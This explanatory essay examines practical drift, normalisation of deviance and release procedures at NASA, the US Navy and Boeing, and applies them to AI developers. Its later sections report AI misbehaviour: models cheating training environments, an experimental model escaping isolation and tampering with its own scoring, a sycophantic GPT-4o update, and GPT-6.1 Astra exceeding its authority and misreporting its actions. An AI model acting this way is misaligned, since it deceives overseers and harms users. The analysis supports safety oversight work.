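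Investigators found no culprit in almost two years. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate, offered **practical drift** as an explanation, meaning the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners had written detailed rules for coordinating the two services' aircraft, but the services seldom needed each other in daily flying, so each adapted the rules to its own work. Army helicopters regularly entered the zone before the fighters had searched it, although the written order required the fighters to go first. Helicopter crews also kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside the zone.

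These habits caused no trouble within the Army. They became dangerous because the fighter pilots still expected everyone to follow the written order, so they did not expect to find friendly aircraft already in the zone. This kind of danger arises when one group relies on a rule that another group has abandoned. It does not arise if everyone follows the rule or everyone knows that it is no longer followed.

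The same thing could happen in an AI company. An evaluation team might stop checking the network before each test because the infrastructure team blocks outside traffic by default. The infrastructure team might later relax that default because the written procedure requires the evaluation team to check. Both decisions are reasonable, and neither team has any reason to tell the other about its change.

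In Snook's account, practical drift does not need much commercial pressure. Convenience and long separation are enough, which makes it harder to prevent than the drift Rasmussen describes. However, the account rests on one accident, and other operations may have drifted just as far without having one.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of steel segments. At each joint between segments (a field joint), two rubber rings, called O-rings, kept the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

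The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, traced how both organisations came to accept damage to the rings. The first warning came in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, when the joint opened slightly in a pressure test instead of closing, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Marshall engineers repeated the objection in two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems.

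Once the shuttle was flying, the damage grew and the limits moved:

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Left the damage out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not back up the first | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
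| February 1984 | One flight had damaged rings in two joints | Accepted some erosion, because calculations put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past the first ring in two field joints | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | In a nozzle joint from an April flight, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second was damaged too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |
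| December 1985 | A task force was still looking for a solution | Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, and Marshall's tracking system listed it as closed five days before the *Challenger* launch |

Managers had a reason for each decision. In 1984 they relied on a calculation of the maximum damage to a ring and a laboratory test showing that a ring could still seal with more damage than that, although the margin was only about 5%. The damage found in June 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum, but the flights continued. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked why this had not cast doubt on the same calculation for the field joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, gave the plausible explanation that the calculation assumed a ring that had sealed, and that a leak test at too low a pressure had let a bad seal through.

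The leak test, a safety check, made the hazard worse, as Perrow would have expected. Before each flight, staff pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. They raised the test pressure in two steps, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, so that the putty could not hide a bad seal. But the air blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage or escaping gas in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase, and to 88% after the second. Engineers at both organisations knew that the test pressure and the damage were connected.

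Frequent damage probably made each new case less alarming. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly. The system for carrying anomaly reports from one flight to the next therefore contained nothing about erosion. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer working on the repair, had written the request to close the problem while it was still unsolved. He told the commission that he wrote it because he had been asked to.

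Vaughan studied the same decisions for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term **normalisation of deviance** for the process in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster follows. She found a repeating sequence in which engineers saw a sign of danger, managers formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The people involved were competent and believed the flights were safe. In her view they were following NASA's procedures, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

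The commission's evidence supports most of this, with one important exception. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme managers above it, and Marshall did not. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, knew about the constraint or its six consecutive waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness. The commission criticised Marshall's tendency to deal with serious problems internally. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy partly explains why they were not told, since the information was scattered across several review systems, but the procedure was clear and somebody failed to follow it.

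### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings. The year before, they had tested whether a ring stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

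In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. When somebody asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

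Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

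Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers' data were too inconclusive to prove it. When evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. The same charts would have postponed the launch if Thiokol had needed to show that the joint was safe at that temperature. OpenAI's new rule that work stops unless responders can show an alert is false puts the burden of proof where NASA's reviews had normally put it.

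*Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

### What 24 flights could have told them

Mulloy's 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence than they sounded. With no losses in 24 flights, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 12.5% for the loss rate and the exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the true rate could still have been about one in nine. These limits also assume that each flight was representative of the next, but no earlier flight had launched with joints anywhere near as cold as 31°F.

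On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. A pattern appeared when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20 lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows whether its O-rings were damaged.

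These counts match the damage to field joints, the kind that failed on *Challenger*. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about one in 250. The colder flights all came after Marshall had raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which might explain part of the pattern. But six of the 15 flights at that pressure had damage, and the chance that those six would include the four coldest would still be about one in 90. The result is not conclusive with so few flights, but anyone in the conference could have calculated it from data that NASA and Thiokol already had.

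NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after 87 more successful flights. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing, which failed during re-entry, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had been hitting shuttles for years and that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing in orbit had to show first that it was damaged, which they needed the photographs to do. The board, which Vaughan advised, concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident.

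### Rule-breaking on ordinary flights

Airlines can use a Line Operations Safety Audit to find out how often crews depart from rules when nothing goes wrong, which accident reports cannot show. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew does, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see.

James Klinect, John Wilhelm and Robert Helmreich (1999) reported on audits of 184 crews on 314 flights at three airlines. Intentional departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory, made up 54% of the errors observers recorded. Only about 2% of these departures had consequences, which the researchers defined as leading to another error or putting the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong altitude. Errors caused by a lack of skill or knowledge made up only 5% of the total, but 69% had consequences.

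Based on those figures and the rates for the other kinds of error, intentional departures account for more than half of all errors but only about 7% of those with consequences. To reduce dangerous situations in the short term, an airline would do better to spend money on training than on enforcing rules.

A pilot who skips a step 50 times can expect to see a consequence about once, and the crew will usually correct it. This kind of experience teaches people that a rule does not matter. The audits therefore support the first part of the theory of drift, which is that departures are common and seldom have consequences. They provide less evidence for the later part, in which departures grow, because each audit describes an airline at one time. Crews may also behave better when observed, so the true rate of departures is probably higher.

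### Adaptation, hindsight and missing cases

Many departures improve on the rule. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can cause chaos by working to rule. He found operators' violations quite rational even in nuclear power stations, given their workload and the time they had. Procedure writers usually consider one task at a time, but operators often have to do several at once. If an organisation treated every departure as drift, it would punish the people who keep its operations running.

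Learning and drift can look the same from outside, since in both cases an organisation relaxes a limit after gaining experience. They differ in what that experience tested. If engineers understand why a limit is too strict, predict what will happen beyond it and check the prediction, they have learned something. Thiokol did some of this when it cut pieces out of rings to see how much damage they could withstand. But Thiokol and NASA were confident partly because earlier flights had come back, which didn't show how a joint would perform in cold weather or after its first ring had failed.

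Hindsight also makes drift look more obvious than it was. *Challenger*'s managers had to judge the joint alongside many other problems, and some thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Among the engineers, Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures, and Russell, who was trying to repair the joint, also agreed to continue launches. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission believed that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident, but this view oversimplifies the engineers' opinions.

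Boisjoly described the danger specifically before the *Challenger* accident, so the case cannot be dismissed as hindsight. On 31 July 1985, he wrote to Lund that if a field joint failed in the way the nozzle joint had, success would be a "jump ball" and the result could be loss of life. In October, the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling opened a report on the repair's slow progress with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the commission he had not said so to the right people.

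The remaining weakness, which is harder to repair, is that researchers usually look for drift after a disaster and rarely study organisations that drifted without having one. Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies and found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that the process is common, but a process found almost everywhere is a poor predictor of which organisation will have an accident. Neither the airline audits nor the case studies show whether organisations that depart further from their rules later have more accidents, which would be more useful to know.

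### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the process is already under way in AI companies. From *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes they derive four mechanisms, and they look for each in AI development:

| Mechanism | How it leads to drift | Evidence they offer from AI |
|---|---|---|
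| Production pressure | Safety work becomes an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case | Competition between companies and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Companies treat test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that a model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings do not reach the people who could act on them | Safety researchers who resigned and said their companies put products first |
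| Erosion of independent oversight | Overseers come to depend on the organisations they oversee | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence varies in quality. Companies publish their safety policies, so outsiders can verify that they set and enforce most of these policies themselves. But independent oversight can't have eroded if it never existed, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. The resignations also happened, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff. And if a researcher complains that managers overruled a warning, the managers did receive it, so the researcher is describing a disagreement.

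The claim about production pressure is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted in AI just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite in support date from 2018 or earlier and so cannot show what AI companies do now. The case against NASA rests on sworn testimony about a particular meeting, and there is no comparable public evidence about a decision to release an AI model.

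Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI developers are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. They propose that researchers go through successive versions of companies' safety policies and record when each rule became stricter or looser. The changes should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. This is a good test, although the two explanations can be hard to separate because a rival's new model often brings competitive pressure and new safety information in the same week.

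The paper also points out that AI developers often have no agreed standard, a difficulty NASA did not have. Thiokol's engineers could compare a damaged O-ring with a design that allowed no damage. Without such a standard, a practice that would count as a departure in a mature industry may become the norm, and an outsider would then find no deviance to record. The paper gives good reasons to look for drift in AI companies but does not establish that it is happening.

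### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic's account of its training in 2026 is better evidence because it describes a specific safeguard that fell behind. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments, which are sets of tasks with scoring software, and it can learn to cheat if an environment is flawed.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Software searched for flawed ones, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could filter and fix them. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its chain of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

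In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments used in its main training runs for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and misconfigurations. A flagged environment could return only after it was fixed and passed a new certification. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

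The pressure in this account is the kind Rasmussen describes. If teams produce 110 environments a week and reviewers can properly check only 100, a backlog of 260 builds up in half a year. Either training waits for the reviewers, or the reviewers spend less time on each environment. Dismissing a flag is the quickest way to clear it, so the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

Unlike NASA, which never grounded the shuttle to repair the joint, Anthropic then stopped changing its environments until it had rebuilt the reviews. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. A company well advanced in normalising deviance would be unlikely to make such costly decisions.

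The 10% figure doesn't show that quality had declined, because Anthropic gives no earlier figure and a stricter review will find more faults. Anthropic also doesn't report how many valid flags reviewers dismissed, or whether they dismissed more as the queue grew. The whole account comes from the company, which has an interest in presenting the freeze as a success.

In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. The company's released models did not go nearly as far in the same tests. But all of the experimental model's extra training used flawed environments, so the result does not show how much harm a small share of them does in a normal training run.

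Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible would be fairly easy to follow here. Each week the company could plot the length of the review queue against the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, and have a separate team recheck a sample of the dismissals. If reviewers dismiss more flags when the queue is long, and the recheck finds more mistakes among those dismissals, the workload is changing the standard reviewers apply. The company could decide in advance how long the queue may grow before teams must stop adding environments, so that nobody has to argue for a freeze while teams are rushing to finish a model.

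## Release procedures

A limit on a review queue does little unless somebody can stop work when the queue reaches it. A release procedure is meant to give somebody that power just before a system goes to sea, takes off or reaches customers. By then the organisation has usually spent most of the money and promised a date, so refusing is harder than at any earlier stage.

A release decision has five parts: a standard the system must meet, evidence about whether it does, someone who judges the evidence, someone who can refuse the release, and possibly someone who can overrule a refusal. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers judged the evidence correctly and their company at first refused to approve the launch, but its managers then overruled the engineers.

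An AI developer could weaken its release procedure and still claim to have one. Suppose its rule is not to release a model that exceeds its authority in more than 1% of test tasks. The company could raise the limit to 2% after seeing the results, or choose easier tasks. It could also let the team that wants the launch score the doubtful cases, treat the reviewers' refusal as advice, or let the chief executive waive the rule without leaving a record.

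### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks, so *Thresher* could not rise.

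*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. If each of these had only a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a deep dive, the chance that at least one would fail was about 33%. The Navy therefore had evidence of a serious problem before *Thresher* sailed, but its release procedure did not make sailing depend on the test results.

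Two months after the sinking, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says it is still in use. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out and make sure that a flooded submarine can get back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. The Navy identifies the structures and components that matter for SUBSAFE's purpose and applies strict rules to all of them.

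Inside the boundary, workers must create a signed record of each job, such as a weld form or the results of a pressure test. Sullivan told Congress that "Without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification". Even a perfect weld therefore counts as a failure if it has no record. The burden of proof is on the people who want to sail.

Three independent offices then take part in the decision:

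- The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to accept any departure from them.
- The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence that the submarine is fit for sea.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the organisations that do the work, including the Navy's own headquarters.

Each office can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem it raised. A more senior official gives final approval after confirming that the offices agree and discussing any dissent. The Navy follows this procedure before sea trials and again before it allows unrestricted operations. The programme manager, who has the most reason to hurry, cannot relax the standard alone.

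Some audits sample the work and records for one submarine, while others check whether a shipyard or engineering office can still produce work that meets the rules. Certification can also lapse, because any later repair inside the boundary requires new records and signatures before the submarine returns to full service. AI developers need a similar rule for restarts. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on a rebuilt service before it understood what its agents had been doing on the old one.

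### What the loss record shows

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years on average. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years. If losses were independent, the chance of one or none would have been about one in 40,000, so luck is a poor explanation even if *Scorpion* counts against the programme. But the earlier average covers 48 years of changing technology and may overstate the risk in 1962. Better designs and longer experience could explain some of the improvement, as John Downer argues they did for airliners.

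The Navy counts *Scorpion* separately because it had not certified the submarine under SUBSAFE and believes that *Scorpion* sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Sullivan could therefore say that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. Leaving out *Scorpion* is reasonable when judging whether certification works, but a judgement of the Navy's whole release system has to include it, because five years after the loss of *Thresher* the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea.

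SUBSAFE also weakened while its record was good. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of whether the original discipline had lasted. Audits found discrepancies, some components failed, and senior reviewers concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy made its audit office independent in September 1985, and the loss of *Challenger* four months later made the review more urgent.

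Research on drift rarely includes cases like this one, in which an organisation found its own decline before a disaster. The Navy found it by looking at records and work in progress, which can deteriorate for years before a submarine sinks. It also requires staff to attend annual training in which they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even so, Sullivan told Congress he worried that staff cuts might leave the Navy without enough engineers to oversee the work properly.

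### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX also went through a formal release procedure, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because a sensor gave it a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one, so it could not detect the error.

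The fullest account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes how Boeing expected pilots to correct any MCAS malfunction, although they did not know what they were guarding against. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react to such a problem within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or their pilots.

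On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

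The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, who were supposed to act on the regulator's behalf. In 2015, one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about false readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted them and the representative did not tell the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and none reported it. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

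Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

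A countdown clock does not prove that pressure changed anyone's judgement, but the minutes of a June 2013 meeting are stronger evidence. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function. Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and an authorised representative agreed. The employees were using this description to influence how closely the regulator would examine MCAS.

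| Part of the decision | SUBSAFE | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed rules, which the programme manager cannot waive | FAA rules, applied to a system that Boeing presented as an extension of an old one |
| Evidence | A signed record for every critical item | Boeing kept its worst test result to itself and did not repeat the failure analysis |
| Who judges | Technical staff and auditors outside the programme | Often Boeing's own employees, acting for the FAA |
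| Who can refuse | Any of three offices | The FAA, which lacked the information it needed to refuse |
| Who can overrule | The technical authority can accept a departure after full discussion | FAA managers, who had sided with Boeing against their own experts in other safety disputes |

The difference between SUBSAFE and Boeing may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a Navy officer defending his programme described how SUBSAFE is supposed to work, while congressional staff looked for what had gone wrong at Boeing. They still differ in an important way, since a missing record prevents approval in SUBSAFE, whereas withholding a test result at Boeing made approval easier.

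Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. If so, following the existing procedure more strictly would not have kept the aircraft on the ground.

### An update that testers thought felt wrong

An AI developer usually controls all five parts. It writes the standard, runs most of the tests, employs the people who judge the results, and decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, shows how such a decision can go wrong even when no one hides anything.

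OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

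The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial relied partly on those ratings too. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in a trial that measured it. Similarly, a second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer is likely to repeat an error in it. The expert testers' doubts deserved more weight because the testers used a different method.

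Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trial override the testers. But it is not clear that the testers had refused anything. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Measures of the model's own misbehaviour were mainly used to track progress. The testers' position resembled that of Boisjoly at Thiokol, who had good reason for concern but could not put a number on it.

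By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some mistakes are much less serious when a developer can withdraw a release, an option a navy does not have after a submarine sinks. But a rollback does not undo the advice people received over the weekend, and a developer could not recall a model whose weights it had published.

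OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even if they came from testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. It also concluded that no launch is small. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and Boeing had presented MCAS as an extension of older software. A release procedure that examines small changes less closely gives staff a reason to call changes small. It may also miss changes that look harmless individually but cause trouble together, which OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

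### Anthropic's conditional pause

A company can also change its standard openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy replaces the pledge with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

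The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a cautious developer stops and its rivals continue, the world still gets the dangerous capability, and the cautious developer has less influence over what happens next. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure may also do better to say so beforehand than to keep a rule that nobody believes.

The objection to the new condition is that it lets Anthropic continue when competition is close, which is when a commitment to stop matters most. If three developers with similar models adopted this rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the subject *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

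The title's prediction was too strong. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and both Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some work later in the year. But these were temporary halts to particular activities, while the old pledge concerned development itself. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) notes that the chief executives of both companies joined calls in September for slower development. A collective slowdown would avoid the main objection to pausing alone, but it requires rivals to keep their promises and a way to check that they do.

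### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that in some tests the model went beyond its task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, because it did not always report its actions accurately. However, it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain said that OpenAI had to balance the model's persistence against these risks, since the persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles can also lead it to exceed its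 limits.

OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference because of the model's behaviour, even though its abilities had improved. The decision is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release its own product, and it is the kind of refusal OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

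However, the circumstances made refusal easier than usual. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, and it had just paused training of its most capable models. It had also started selling GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers still had a very capable model without the upgrade. The decision does not show what OpenAI would do if it had no recent product to sell and a rival had just taken the lead.

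Outsiders also cannot check how the decision was made. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal. Without the scores and the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing the results. They also cannot tell who made the decision or whether anyone argued for release. Although a refusal makes news, outsiders cannot distinguish a doubtful approval from a sound one, so they do not know how many earlier models passed with similar faults.

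The choice of test can determine whether a new model looks safer than an older one. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as its most aligned and cited a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations. Both results can be true because the tests differ. But a company that relied only on its own test would have thought the problem was solved, while an outsider who saw only the institute's result would have thought it was getting worse.

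Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to find out why the model had got worse and to keep refining it. On 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

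The new model is also riskier by OpenAI's own ratings. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it reached the critical level for cybersecurity and was the company's first public model rated high for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem, and commercial pressure does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard. The best evidence would be GPT-6.2's scores on the two evaluations that held back GPT-6.1, along with a dated record of the passing score. Together, these would show whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered the passing score.

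### What outside auditors could add

An outside auditor could examine that record without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts verify leading developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have access to confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

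The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. The second gives auditors more access and a view of risks across the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, though auditors at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor today could therefore expose many honest mistakes, but might not catch a company determined to mislead.

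The Boeing case shows why independence matters as much as access, since the authorised representatives had plenty of access but worked for the company they were checking. Auditors whom a developer hires and can replace would face a milder version of the same conflict. To reduce it, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits. They also want a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have useful experience but also a stake in the demand for audits.

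Auditors would also need to question the company's standard. If they had checked only whether OpenAI followed its own procedure in April 2025, they would probably have approved the GPT-4o update, because it passed the tests that could block a launch. The proposal addresses this by letting auditors choose their own measures and compare a company with industry best practice.

Making audits fast enough is a harder problem. METR's initial agreement to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents ran for eight weeks. If an audit of that length had begun the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it would still have been under way when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's findings can go out of date within days or weeks. They recommend detailed periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, combined with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major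 releases or incidents. In a fast-moving company, the periodic reviews may be the most useful, because the people who can refuse a release change less often than the models do.

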